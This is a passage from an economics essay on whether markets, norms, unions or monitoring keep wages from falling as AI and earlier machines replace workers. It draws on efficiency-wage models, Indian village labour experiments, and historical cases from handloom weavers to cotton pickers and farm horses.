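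3. When unemployment is steady, as many people find jobs as lose them. It follows that a + b = b/u.

Together these give the lowest wage at which people do not slack:

w = z + e + (e/q) · (r + b/u)

Together, the first two terms are the least a person would accept to take the job. The third is the premium for not slacking. It grows without limit as unemployment approaches zero, because someone who could start an equally good job tomorrow has nothing to fear from dismissal. So some people must be out of work. They would accept less than the going wage, but they can't convince an employer that they would work hard at that lower wage.

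### What better monitoring does to the premium

Suppose a worker would need $10,000 a year to make up for the effort of the job, and would also get $10,000 a year when out of work. Suppose too that jobs last five years on average, and that unemployment and the discount rate are both 5%. The wage premium then depends on how quickly employers catch people who slack.

| Average time before the employer notices | Premium | Wage |
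| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | $40,500 | $60,500 |
| 3 months | $10,125 | $30,125 |
| 1 month | $3,375 | $23,375 |
| 1 week | $779 | $20,779 |

AI could move many jobs down this table. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that monitor the calls, screens and keystrokes of customer service staff, and devices that track the movements of Amazon workers. If an employer who used to need a year to catch a worker shirking now needs a month, more than nine tenths of the wage premium disappears. Part of it would come back, because firms hire more people when labour is cheaper, and workers fear dismissal less when unemployment is lower. But in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, better monitoring still lowers both wages and unemployment.

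Keystrokes are a crude measure of effort, and some work is hard to judge even for an expert who sees all of it, so a wage premium could last longer in research or management than in a call centre. Under this version of the theory, people whose work is easy to record have the least protection, and Shapiro and Stiglitz thought the theory mattered most in lower-paid, less skilled jobs.

Better records might even remove the need for a premium, because workers could instead put down a deposit and lose it if the employer caught them slacking. Shapiro and Stiglitz argue that this rarely works because many workers don't have the money and an employer could invent an offence to keep the deposit. If AI produced a record that a court could check, the second problem would be less serious. Workers with savings could then offer deposits and undercut those without, just as people with land undercut the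 landless in Dasgupta and Ray's model.

AI can make slacking more tempting, so that employers have to pay more to prevent it. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a team of three people who work one after another, where the employer may replace some of them with AI. In an all-human team, anyone who slacks risks discouraging those who come later and ruining the project. An AI keeps working regardless, so slacking does less damage. To prevent it, the employer has to pay more to whichever of the first two workers it keeps, while the last worker's pay stays the same.

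### When a machine can do the same job

If a machine can perfectly substitute for a worker, the shirking version also produces a threshold for exclusion. Employers will not pay a person more than the machine costs. If that cost is below the wage needed to prevent slacking at current unemployment, they hire fewer people, and unemployment rises until fear of dismissal makes up for the lower pay. The table uses the same numbers as before and assumes that competition keeps the wage equal to the machine's cost.

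| Yearly cost of the machine | Unemployment if employers take a year to notice slacking | Unemployment if they take a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60,500 | 5% | 0.4% |
| $40,000 | 10% | 0.8% |
| $30,000 | 21% | 1.7% |
| $25,000 | 44% | 3.4% |
| $22,000 | No jobs | 8.5% |
| $20,000 | No jobs | No jobs |

The need to motivate people determines how many of them have jobs, but it does not protect their pay, because wages fall with the machine's cost all the way down. With slow monitoring, employers stop hiring people once the machine costs less than $22,500, because even the prospect of permanent unemployment would not make people work hard for less than that. With faster monitoring, employers keep hiring people until the machine's cost falls to about $20,200. Monitoring that removes the premium could therefore also help people keep their jobs longer.

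Nobody in this example works for less than $20,000, however good the monitoring is. Half of that is the income people receive when they are out of work, which in most rich countries depends on the government. A higher benefit would raise both the lowest wage at which anyone works and the machine cost at which the last jobs disappear. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that benefits can increase unemployment in this way even if people look for work just as hard.

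### Fair pay and impersonal managers

Employers may also pay more because workers respond to generosity with effort, which economists call *gift exchange*, or because workers put in less effort when they think their pay is unfair. Korinek and Stiglitz note that automation could strengthen the reaction to unfair pay. If a firm's owners are visibly getting richer, workers may resent a pay cut that the owners could easily afford not to make. The lost effort could then cost the firm more than it saved on wages. This gives employers a reason to share some of the gains from AI with their staff, but only while they still need the staff's effort.

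AI managers might weaken that reaction. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, 382 people tried to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively. The researchers randomly assigned each worker a human manager, a human advised by an AI, or one of two AI systems.

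| Manager | Average pay per round | Workers' motivation compared with a human manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| AI that follows set rules | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Lower |

Workers felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves, but this reaction was much weaker with the rule-based AI. The researchers suggest that people are less inclined to see disrespect in a machine's decision, and warn that this could let employers cut pay without the protest that would normally restrain them.

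Nobody in the experiment had their pay cut, so it does not show that people accept pay cuts from an AI. The workers under the rule-based system never learned that a human manager would have paid them more. They also couldn't talk to each other, and the session lasted about 40 minutes. In a real workplace, colleagues compare pay and remember what they earned last year. The drop in motivation under the harsher system suggests there is a limit to what people will accept even from a machine. But that system also judged people differently, so low pay may not be the only reason for the drop.

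### Turnover and slow adjustment

Steven Salop argued in 1979 that firms raise wages to stop people from leaving. Suppose replacing an employee costs $6,000, and an extra $1,000 a year in pay cuts the share of staff who leave each year from 40% to 20%. The firm saves $1,200 a year per employee, which is more than the rise costs. If AI sped up training and cut the replacement cost to $3,000, the saving would fall to $600 and the firm would not offer the rise. High unemployment would have a similar effect, because people hold on to their jobs when there are few others. Employers are therefore likely to offer the least extra pay when workers most need a floor under their wages.

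All these motives can still delay a fall in wages. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, when demand for labour drops, a firm can't cut pay straight away without tempting its staff to slack, so cuts become worthwhile only as unemployment rises. Korinek and Stiglitz add that if morale depends on what people earned last year, wages may stay too high for full employment long after a labour-saving invention. In the extreme case, employers never cut wages, and the unemployment lasts until something else changes.

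The early American evidence on AI looks a little like this. Employers have hired fewer young people in exposed occupations, while base pay has barely moved. But pay may be steady for reasons unrelated to productivity. In some Indian villages, wages rise in good years and then don't come back down, and neither hunger nor employers' fear of slacking explains this well.

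## Why do village wages stay up when many lack work?

Labourers in rural India usually work by the day for whichever farmer or contractor needs them. Hardly any belong to a union, employers mostly ignore minimum wage laws, and a typical job lasts one to three days, so an employer could cut pay within a week. Yet men who live mainly from wage labour have paid work on only about 46% of days (Breza and Kaur, 2024, *Unemployment in Informal Labor Markets in Developing Countries*). If pay adjusted freely, it would fall until everyone who wanted a job at the going wage had one. So either these men prefer to do something else on the other days, or village wages have a floor.

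### Hiring a quarter of the men away

In *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021) tested this by hiring workers away from villages and observing those who stayed. Between 2014 and 2018, they advertised temporary factory jobs in 60 villages in the eastern state of Odisha. The work was indoors, not very tiring, and paid at least the going wage. About 42% of potential workers signed up. In a random half of the villages, the researchers hired 24% of the male casual workforce on average, for two to four weeks. In the other half, they hired between one and five men.

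In a simple example of the test, ten men in a village want work at the going wage, but there are only five jobs. If four of the men leave for the factory, the other six share the same five jobs. The employment rate among those who remain rises from 50% to 83%, and employers have no reason to raise pay. But if the five men without jobs had not wanted work at that wage, employers who lost workers would have had to offer more or make do with fewer.

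Both happened, at different times of year. The researchers avoided August and December, when planting and harvesting peak, and grouped the other ten months by how much work there usually was.

| | Slack months | Busier months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual daily pay | 254 rupees | 252 rupees |
| Change in pay | None detectable | Up 5% |
| Change in paid work in the village as a whole, leaving out the factory jobs | None detectable | Down 22% |
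| Change in paid work for men who signed up but stayed behind | Up 38% | None detectable |

In the busier months, pay rose within about a week and each day of factory work displaced 0.28 days of work in the village, as a textbook would predict. In the slack months, almost a quarter of the men left, but employers filled the same number of jobs at the same wage. Labour rationing therefore affected at least a quarter of the labour supply in those months. The true figure could be higher, because the test can't detect more rationing than the number of workers removed.

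Slack-season pay could have risen by up to 1.9%, the top of the margin of error, without being detected. But for a rise that small to explain the extra work, men would have had to respond by working 12% to 63% more days, which is hard to believe. The extra work also disappeared once the factory jobs ended and everyone was back in the village.

The first row of the table is the most relevant to a wage floor. Men who had signed up had about a third less paid work in slack months than in busier ones, but their daily wage was the same. In a slack month they had a wage job on only 14.5% of days, so a daily wage of 254 rupees brought in about 37 rupees a day on average.

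### Shopkeepers who would rather have a job

Nearly nine in ten of the men had a household business, such as a small farm, a vegetable stall or a trade in firewood, so they could work for themselves when nobody hired them. When jobs opened up in the slack months, the men who had stayed behind cut the time they spent working for themselves by 24%. That estimate is only borderline significant, but the effect was larger and clearer among people across the village with little land per head, who cut the work they did on their own farms by 64%.

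These people preferred the going wage to what they could earn on their own, so their own businesses can't have kept that wage from falling. The Odisha results suggest a gap between wages and subsistence earnings like the one Lewis described, but they don't show why it persisted.

Ordinary surveys would have missed most of this because they usually count people as unemployed only if they did no work at all. By that measure, the factory jobs made no clear difference in slack months. Breza and colleagues also asked whether people would have taken a job at the going wage that day, whatever else they were doing. The share who wanted such a job but didn't have one fell by 7 percentage points, close to the rise in employment. Breza and Kaur point out that American surveys have the same weakness, since someone who can't find a job and turns to gig work counts as employed. If AI pushed people from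 salaried jobs into driving for an app, the unemployment rate might barely move.

### Pay that rises with the rain

*Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets* (Kaur 2014) uses rainfall to study farm wages in more than 600 Indian districts from 1956 to 2009. A good monsoon increases the harvest and the demand for labour that year, but it does not make the land more productive the year after. Wages should therefore rise in the year of good rain and fall back the next.

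Village wages rose in years of good rain but did not fall in droughts. They also stayed up after a good year, so employers hired fewer people. Total farm employment in the following year was 9% lower than it would have been without the good rain. The landless and people with small plots bore most of the loss, and those with plots spent more time working on them.

This floor is set in rupees, so rising prices erode it. When inflation was above 6%, Kaur could not detect any lasting effect of a good year on the real wage. At 6% inflation, a wage that stayed at 200 rupees would buy half as much after twelve years. Employers and workers seem to accept this erosion. Kaur asked 396 of them, in 34 villages, whether certain decisions about pay were fair. About 64% thought it unfair to cut wages in a severe drought, and 62% thought it unfair after a surge in unemployment. Only 9% thought an equivalent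 cut through inflation was unfair.

The floor is therefore whatever workers were last paid. It may be far above what people need to live on or, after enough inflation, below it. If AI made prices fall, a wage that nobody would cut would buy more each year, and employers would have a growing reason not to hire at that wage.

### Evidence that village wages do move

Other economists have concluded that rural wages are flexible. Mark Rosenzweig argued in the 1980s that they respond to supply and demand much as in a competitive market. Seema Jayachandran found in 2006 that bad harvests lower Indian farm wages. Wages fall most where workers are poor, have little access to banks and can't easily move away, because these workers have to keep working even as pay drops.

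Kaur does not think these findings contradict hers, because inflation often lets real wages fall without anyone cutting pay in rupees. The Odisha experiment also helps reconcile the two views, since pay in the same villages was flexible in busier months and rigid in slack ones. That seems right, but Jayachandran's result still makes this floor hard to rely on. Workers who refuse low pay have to go without money for a while, and those who most need a floor are the least able to do that.

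Employment can also be low when jobs are not scarce. In *Labor Markets in Developing Countries*, Breza and Kaur (2025) cite growing evidence that people often prefer self-employment or no job to the wage jobs available, especially low-skilled work in the formal sector. If an employer has to pay more to attract these people, the reason is their reservation wage rather than job rationing.

### Working for less when the neighbours can hear

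In the slack season, many unemployed labourers in Odisha would have been better off taking a job at slightly less than the going wage. *Social Norms as a Determinant of Aggregate Labor Supply* (Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy, 2019) investigated why they didn't. The Journal of Political Economy published the study in October 2025, and the figures here come from the February 2024 revision.

The researchers worked with one farmer in each of 183 villages. Each farmer went to the homes of two or three randomly selected men and offered them a day's work, such as weeding. In some villages the job paid the going wage, and in others it paid 10% less. The researchers also varied who else knew the wage. In some villages the men heard it in the street, with about five onlookers. In others they heard it indoors, either with the farmer present or from a researcher who kept it secret from the farmer. The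 table shows how many of the men who regularly did farm work took the job.

| Who knew the wage | Took the job at the going wage | Took the job at 10% less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker, farmer and neighbours | 37% | 1.8% |
| Worker and farmer | 36% | 19% |
| Worker only | 33% | 26% |

At the going wage, men were as likely to accept a job in public as in private. At the lower wage, about a quarter accepted in private and almost none in public. Over the week, men who were offered the lower wage in public earned about half as much in wages as those offered it in private, though that estimate is imprecise. Few of the men who turned the job down found other work to make up for the lost day.

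The villages had no union, and nine in ten workers said labourers held no meetings to discuss wages. But nine in ten also said that others would be angry with someone who worked for less, and 59% thought others would hurt that person's chances of getting work, for example by not recommending them. They had a practical reason to object, since 60% expected employers to use one man's low wage to push down everyone else's.

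To test whether people would punish someone for working below the going wage, the researchers gave other workers some money and told them about a man who had taken a job. They could give up part of the money to reduce what he received. Nobody punished men who had worked for the going wage, but 37% paid to punish those who had accepted less. They did so even when the man lived in a distant village and could not have affected their own pay, so the norm seems to be partly moral.

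In villages where news about wages travelled slowly, men were nearly as willing to accept low pay when the offer was made in the street as when it was made indoors. This fits the idea that they feared the reaction of people who weren't there to hear the offer. It is weaker evidence than the main result, because villages where news travels slowly may differ in other ways too.

The experiment was unusual in that farmers don't normally bring along researchers who offer a secret wage and deliver it in an envelope. The researchers also paid the men the missing 10% afterwards so that nobody had to lie about what they had earned, although the men didn't know this when they decided. Neither feature explains why the neighbours' presence mattered only when the wage was low.

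### Which explanation fits best

The two main efficiency-wage theories from the previous section explain this evidence poorly. If employers paid well to make workers fear losing their jobs, they should have raised pay when the factory hired a quarter of the men and dismissal became less of a threat to the rest, but they didn't in the slack months. That theory also doesn't obviously explain why jobs would be rationed in one season and not in another.

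If employers paid well to keep workers fed, wages that rose in a busy month should have fallen back once the men came home, since food cost no more than before. Two weeks after the men returned, Breza and colleagues found that pay was still about 4% higher than in the comparison villages and that there was less paid work. Depending on the method, the pay difference is either borderline statistically significant or not significant. Kaur's data strengthen the case against the nutrition theory, because they show wages failing to fall back in the same way across hundreds of districts and five decades.

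A third possibility is that employers and workers have an unspoken deal to keep pay steady through good and bad seasons. Under the simplest versions of this theory, wages wouldn't stay up after a temporary rise either, but the researchers do not rule the theory out.

They think two other explanations fit better. Workers may resent pay cuts and respond by working badly, so employers don't try to cut pay. Or workers may behave like an informal union and refuse to undercut each other. The wage-cut experiment supports the second explanation, because men who simply resented low pay would have turned it down in private too. But both explanations could be true in the same village, since men who accept low pay may still work badly. An article by the American Economic Association about Kaur's research reports that almost half of the labourers surveyed would weed less carefully if paid less than the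 going rate.

Workers may also resent earning less than the people beside them. Breza and Kaur describe another Indian experiment, in which workers who earned less than their two teammates produced 22% less than people on the same pay whose teammates earned no more than they did. An employer who found someone willing to work for less might gain little by putting them in a team with people on the normal wage.

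Breza and colleagues say the hiring experiment gives only "a suggestive glimpse" of the causes, and Breza and Kaur call the reason for such high unemployment an open question. The norm against undercutting may be common. More than 95% of the butchers, taxi drivers, food sellers and urban day labourers they surveyed in Kenya and India said it was unacceptable to undercut the going price. But these are survey answers, and people may behave differently when they badly need a customer.

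### Who gains from the norm

A norm that keeps some people out of work can be good for workers as a group. Suppose farms in a village hire 60 people a day at 200 rupees and would hire 63 at 180. Workers earn 12,000 rupees in total at the higher wage and 11,340 at the lower one. Breza and colleagues make a rough calculation of this kind and find that a wage floor lets workers get substantially more from employers while reducing output only slightly.

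Who benefits from the higher wage depends on how people share the jobs. If 100 workers take turns, each averages 120 rupees a day at the higher wage and 113 at the lower one, so they all have a reason to support the norm. If the same 40 people never get a job, they gain nothing from the norm and have good reason to break it. Taking turns is more plausible in India because farm jobs are short and workers constantly move between employers. But the hiring experiment did not establish whether farmers pick the best workers first. Someone who lost an office job to AI and had no prospect of another would be like the 40 who never get work, and might be much less willing to refuse lower pay for the sake of people who still had jobs.

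Breza and colleagues find that where more labourers belong to the same caste, and so have closer ties, wages are more rigid and employment falls further when demand for labour drops. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if solidarity protects pay and reduces employment.

### What a machine does to the norm

Workers in a village can keep their wage up only if employers can't hire more cheaply elsewhere. In Odisha, farmers pay about 12% more for workers from outside the village, partly to cover travel, which gives locals some protection from competition. If people in the next village would work for 200 rupees, locals can't hold out for much more than 224. But farmers do hire outsiders when they have to. When the researchers hired men away in the busier months, the share of employers who brought in outsiders rose by 6.6 percentage points, from less than 4%.

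A machine gives farmers a new alternative to village workers, and it could cost far less than hiring people from the next village, who probably have a wage norm of their own. Suppose farmers can get a day's weeding from a machine for 190 rupees. If the villagers accept 180, the farms hire at least 63 of them. If they hold out for 200, none of them gets any weeding work, whereas before the machine, holding out lost them only three jobs. They would do better to lower the going wage together, but that may be hard to arrange among people who punish anyone for working below it, and they would have to do it again each time machines became cheaper.

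The punishments don't work on a machine either, because it doesn't need a recommendation for its next job or a loan from a neighbour. Workers can still punish the farmer who uses it, and farmers seem to worry about this. The researchers paid the farmers in the wage-cut experiment partly to compensate them for any complaints about offering less than the going wage. A farmer who uses a machine for weeding but needs people for the harvest has much more to fear from angry labourers than one whose machines do everything. The company that supplies the AI may be in another country, out of the workers' reach.

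Everyone in a village can see a machine in a field, but office workers may not find out that their employer has given part of their work to software. AI could also make it harder to see when people undercut each other. Someone who bids for translation work online doesn't know who else is bidding or what they charge, so the bid is more like an offer made indoors than one made in the street.

### When workers get it in writing

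Unions can partly address this by bargaining with employers over both pay and the use of machines. The best-known recent example is the contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and the companies that run ports on the American East and Gulf coasts. About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024, and members approved the contract in February 2025. The contract, which runs until September 2030, raises pay by about 62% over six years and bans fully automated port equipment. Employers can still introduce partly automated machinery on terms that protect jobs.

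The dockworkers' contract gives them protection against machines that the village norm doesn't provide. Employers can't hide a new crane, and the union can take them to arbitration for breaking the agreement. The contract also covers the major ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping company can't get cheaper handling just by using the next port down the coast. This wage floor is partly political because courts can enforce the contract, and farm labourers in Odisha have no similar agreement.

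Performers have more difficulty, because a studio can copy their voices. Video game actors went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and approved a new contract a year later. Companies that signed it need an actor's consent to make a digital replica and have to disclose how they use it. Actors can also suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company can't use their replicas to generate new lines and break the strike, a threat the villagers never faced. But the contract binds only the companies that signed it, so other studios can still sell games with synthetic voices to the same players.

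Neither contract guarantees work to people outside the trade. Many Americans would operate a crane for less than dockworkers earn, but the dockworkers' contract doesn't help them, just as the going wage doesn't help a labourer in Odisha who can't find a farmer to hire him. The contract can also protect the jobs it covers only while there is enough work, and traffic may shift to ports in Canada or Mexico if American ones become too expensive.

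The port companies agreed to these terms because a strike would have stopped most of the container traffic on two coasts. They could not have kept the ports running without the dockworkers, even with the automated cranes that already existed elsewhere. When the contract runs out in 2030, how much the union can demand will depend on whether the companies still need dockworkers to run the ports.

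## What happened to pay when machines replaced workers before?

English cotton weavers in the early nineteenth century had no contract like the dockworkers'. They had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. If markets put a floor under pay without help from unions or governments, we should see it in cases like theirs.

### Handloom weavers

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how spinning machines at first made weaving a good job. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 it took 300. Yarn became cheap, and more weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. Many of the spinners who had lost their work took up weaving because it was easy to learn and they could do it at home. Between about 1780 and 1800, weavers are said to have earned 40 shillings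 for a four-day week.

Then their pay collapsed. There were 12 pence in a shilling, so a wage of 240 pence in the table is 20 shillings.

| Year | Weekly pay of a handloom weaver | Number of handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1806 | 240 pence | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1830–31 | 75 pence | 240,000 | 187,000 |

Consumer prices rose by about 10% between the early 1800s and the early to mid-1820s, so real wages fell even more than money wages. By 1820 a weaver's real wage was about a quarter of its peak. Weavers worked longer to make up for lower rates, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, by the 1830s. If these figures are right, a day's pay had dropped by about nine tenths. After rent and loom repairs, a weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire had about 47 shillings a week left for food and clothes in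 1814, and less than 8 in 1833.

Crowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay, since the number of weavers grew by 30% between 1806 and 1820. Weaving was the trade people could enter when they had nothing better, like running a market stall in Lewis's cities. There were at first too few power looms to explain the whole fall. Britain had only 2,400 in 1813, yet by 1815 average pay across the cotton industry had already fallen by a quarter from its 1806 level. In 1820 there were 14,150. Even at the speed they reached a few years later, up to seven and a half times that of a handloom, they would have done the work of about 106,000 weavers, less than half the total. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, and machines were clearly holding pay down.

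Surprisingly few handloom weavers left the trade, even though they earned less than factory workers from about 1815 and the gap was more than 20% by 1820. They had few places to go. In 1820 the factories employed about half as many people as handloom weaving did, and they preferred women and children, who were cheaper. Enclosure of common land had also made it harder to go back to farming. Some historians instead put the weavers' reluctance down to stubbornness, because a man who moved to a factory gave up control over his day.

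The number of handloom weavers fell once other work appeared, as factories expanded and railway building began in the 1830s. There were 135,000 weavers in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. Economists disagree about when workers in general began to gain. In one series, average real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, and in another, which Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, they rose by 25%. Both show the collapse in weavers' wages. Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity became widely shared only after about 1850, when a weaver aged 20 in 1806 would have been 64.

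### Threshing machines

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English farm labourers used to do it by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and it provided up to half of their winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). One landowner from Canterbury counted 23 barns in his parish where at least 15 men could find threshing work until May. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker fivefold, and water-powered ones tenfold. The machines created few jobs for the men because women and boys could run them.

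The damage is clearer in days of work than in the day wage. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce a series in which farm workers averaged 23 pence a day in the 1810s and 21 pence in the 1830s, while prices fell from their wartime peak. A national average could hide bigger falls in the wheat-growing counties, but Caprettini and Voth, in a summary quoted by Conversable Economist (2019), say only that the machines "arguably" depressed rural wages.

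Reported winter unemployment was 7.6% where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. The same paper's table of averages lists winter unemployment as 12.8%, so the lower figures probably measure how much unemployment rose between summer and winter. Either way, the machines made no difference to unemployment in summer, when nobody threshed.

In August 1830, labourers in Kent began the Captain Swing riots, which spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes known to have threshing machines and 13.6% of the others. A bad harvest and news of revolutions abroad also played a part.

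Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to test whether machines helped cause the riots. Only wheat was worth threshing by machine, and farmers preferred to grow it on lighter soils. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, although they had been no more violent before. The method implies that each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, when the average parish had 0.3. That estimate is too high to take literally, and the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these parishes had appeared in the newspaper advertisements that Caprettini and Voth used to find machines.

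Labourers' alternatives seem to have mattered a great deal. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, presumably because people could leave. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, so that labourers could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, but the pattern fits Lewis's account of why employers gain when workers have no land to fall back on. Labourers with neither land nor a town nearby were left with poor relief, which was already under strain.

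### Cotton pickers in the American South

In 1948 International Harvester began selling a machine that picked cotton. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, studied 12 states from 1949 to 1964. Over those years the amount of cotton picked by hand fell by roughly three quarters, or about 9% a year, and pickers' real pay per 100 pounds fell by 31%.

The table shows what it cost growers to harvest a pound of cotton, in cents at 1960 prices. The cost of picking by hand includes what they spent on finding, moving and housing workers.

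| Region | By machine, 1949 | By hand, 1949 | By machine, 1964 | By hand, 1964 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

In Restrepo's model, people who compete with a machine can't earn more than the machine costs. Cotton picking in the Southeast nearly fits this prediction. Hand picking there cost about the same as machine picking or less until 1960, and growers gathered nearly all their cotton by hand through the 1950s. They switched quickly once machines became reliably cheaper. In the other two regions, the cost of hand picking also fell, but pay stayed above the machine's cost until the work disappeared.

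Some growers kept their pickers for years after machine picking became cheaper. Until the late 1950s, people weeded and thinned better than any machine or chemical, and growers who dismissed their pickers in autumn would have had nobody to weed in spring. Once herbicides took over the weeding, these growers had no reason left to keep the pickers.

Economists disagree about whether machines pushed people out of the cotton fields or better jobs drew them away. Peterson and Kislev's *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher wages elsewhere. Grove and Heinicke reply that if other employers had been bidding workers away, pickers' pay should have risen, but it fell. They attribute about half or more of the decline to cheaper machines and at most 26% to higher wages outside farming. Falling cotton prices and a federal programme that paid farmers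 to take land out of cotton also contributed. Grove and Heinicke's argument about pay is persuasive for the 1950s, but Peterson and Kislev's data start in 1930 and include the Second World War, when factories and the army left growers short of workers.

Before the machine arrived, migration out of the South had supported the pay of those who stayed by making labour scarcer. In a preliminary draft, *The Great Migration's Impact on Southern Inequality*, Chapel and Hung (2024) rank counties by how many residents left the South between 1910 and 1940. Black workers' weekly wages in 1940 were 1.3% higher for each percentile a county rose in that ranking. Many more people left after 1949, but growers' need for pickers fell faster than the number of pickers.

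The federal government paid for much of the research that mechanised cotton, but petitions to help displaced workers retrain or move failed. Parts of the old cotton belt were still among the poorest places in rural America when Grove and Heinicke wrote.

### Women's work on Indian farms

The number of tractors in India tripled between 1999 and 2011, from 2 million to 6 million. In *Gendering Technological Change*, Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan (2020) found that women lost more from this change than men, even though women did less than 10% of the ploughing. Tractors plough deeper and better, which leaves fewer weeds, and women did about 38% of the weeding.

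Afridi and colleagues compared districts with different soils, since loam suits deep ploughing better than clay. Each percentage point of extra mechanised tilling reduced women's labour per hectare by 0.7%, which implies a fall of more than 22% over the whole period. The effect on men's labour was small and not clearly different from zero. Men usually drove the tractors, which made up for some of the ploughing work they lost.

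Daily wage rates for hired workers rose by about 0.6% for each percentage-point increase in farm mechanisation, for both men and women. Men's earnings also rose, but women's did not clearly change despite the higher daily rate, because women worked fewer days. The difference between the sexes is not statistically significant at the usual level.

The published version, *Gender and mechanization* (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2023), also finds that women did not get more work outside farming. The direction of these results is better established than their size. In slides with the same title (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2024), the estimated fall in women's labour is 2.4% per percentage point. Over the whole period, that would have eliminated most of women's farm work, but in surveys the share of rural working-age women employed on farms fell from 39% to 27%. *Agricultural Mechanization and Gendered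 Structural Transformation in India* (Saha, Gulati and Bird) finds that a public job scheme slowed the loss of women's working days but did not offset it.

### Horses

All these people were able to do some other work, even if they couldn't get it. Economists who worry about full automation often cite the example of the horse, because machines replaced it in almost every task.

The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960, according to *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*. Cars and lorries replaced them on the roads, and tractors replaced them in the fields. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports from census figures that American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920. By 1954 they had 4.7 million tractors and only 4.1 million horses and mules.

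Suppose a horse eats $100 of feed a year and does work worth $150. The owner gains $50 a year and has a reason to breed another. If a tractor can then do the same work for $60, the horse's work is also worth only $60, even though the horse is as strong as before. Its work still has value, but less than its feed costs, so the owner loses $40 for every year he keeps it.

Horse prices fell less than one might expect. The average farm horse was worth about $106 in 1910–14 and $84 in January 1939, according to The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013), although the fall in real terms was larger because other prices had risen. Over roughly the same period, the number of horses halved, from a peak of 21.4 million in 1915 to 10.8 million. Prices were still falling in 1940, when a horse sold for $69, down from $77 a year earlier, according to The Twentieth Century's *1940* (2013). Prices held up fairly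 well because owners responded to low prices by breeding millions fewer horses, which made the remaining ones scarcer. This is the Malthusian floor again, except that owners decided how many horses were born.

The change from horses to tractors took decades, partly because horses last a long time. A farmer who already owned a healthy horse might keep working it even if he would never buy another. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* treats the tractor's spread as a question of when to replace old capital, and concludes that farmers switched much faster than most accounts suggest. By the late 1950s, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, farmers used horses mainly to pull light equipment such as planters and cultivators. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in these tasks, but the work supported only a fraction of the old horse population.

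The comparison with people fails in several ways. A horse never earned a wage. Its owner took everything it produced beyond its keep, and decided whether it bred and when it died. Nobody owns workers in this way, and people do not stop existing when hiring them becomes unprofitable. People can also own land and shares, and they can vote, which gives them a claim on output that does not depend on their work. But these advantages protect people's incomes rather than their wages.

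People can also retrain for very different work, whereas a carthorse might learn to pull a plough but not to repair a tractor. This is the biggest reason earlier machines did not do to people what they did to horses. Full automation would remove this advantage, because a retrained worker would face the same competition from machines in the new job as in the old one.

The United States has about 10.3 million horses today, many more than in 1960. Most belong to people who enjoy riding, racing or keeping them. This somewhat supports the idea that demand for human company could keep people in work, but those horses still depend on their owners' money and tastes.

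### Why later wage growth does not settle the question

After mechanisation, wages in Britain and the United States eventually rose far above what weavers or cotton pickers had ever earned. Whether the same would happen with AI depends on why wages recovered.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology created tasks that only people could do. Railways needed drivers and clerks, and modern factories needed people to design, maintain and repair things. This demand for workers raised pay, and unions and wider voting rights later helped. Spinners in the 1780s were lucky that weaving, the next step in making cloth, was still done by hand. When machines later replaced weavers, spinning was already mechanised and no other industry was growing fast enough to employ them.

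In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he had changed his mind, perhaps because of what was happening to the weavers, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor". Some people might still find badly paid work, but he was right that new industries would not raise the demand for people if machines could do all the work in them.

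Past wage growth is also consistent with both sides of the argument. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages recover from one wave of automation after another and collapse only late in the process. Until wages peak, the pattern would look the same in an economy where they never collapse. We therefore can't tell from two centuries of wage growth which economy we are in, unless we know how close machines are to doing everything.

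The record is more informative about people who had no other work to go to. For a man who could only weave and lived where nobody else was hiring, the power loom had almost the same effect as full automation. His pay fell for decades while the economy grew, and Acemoglu and Johnson's figures show no level at which employers or fellow workers stopped the fall. Many Indian women were in a similar position when tractors reduced the need for weeding, except that they lost days of work while the daily wage rose.

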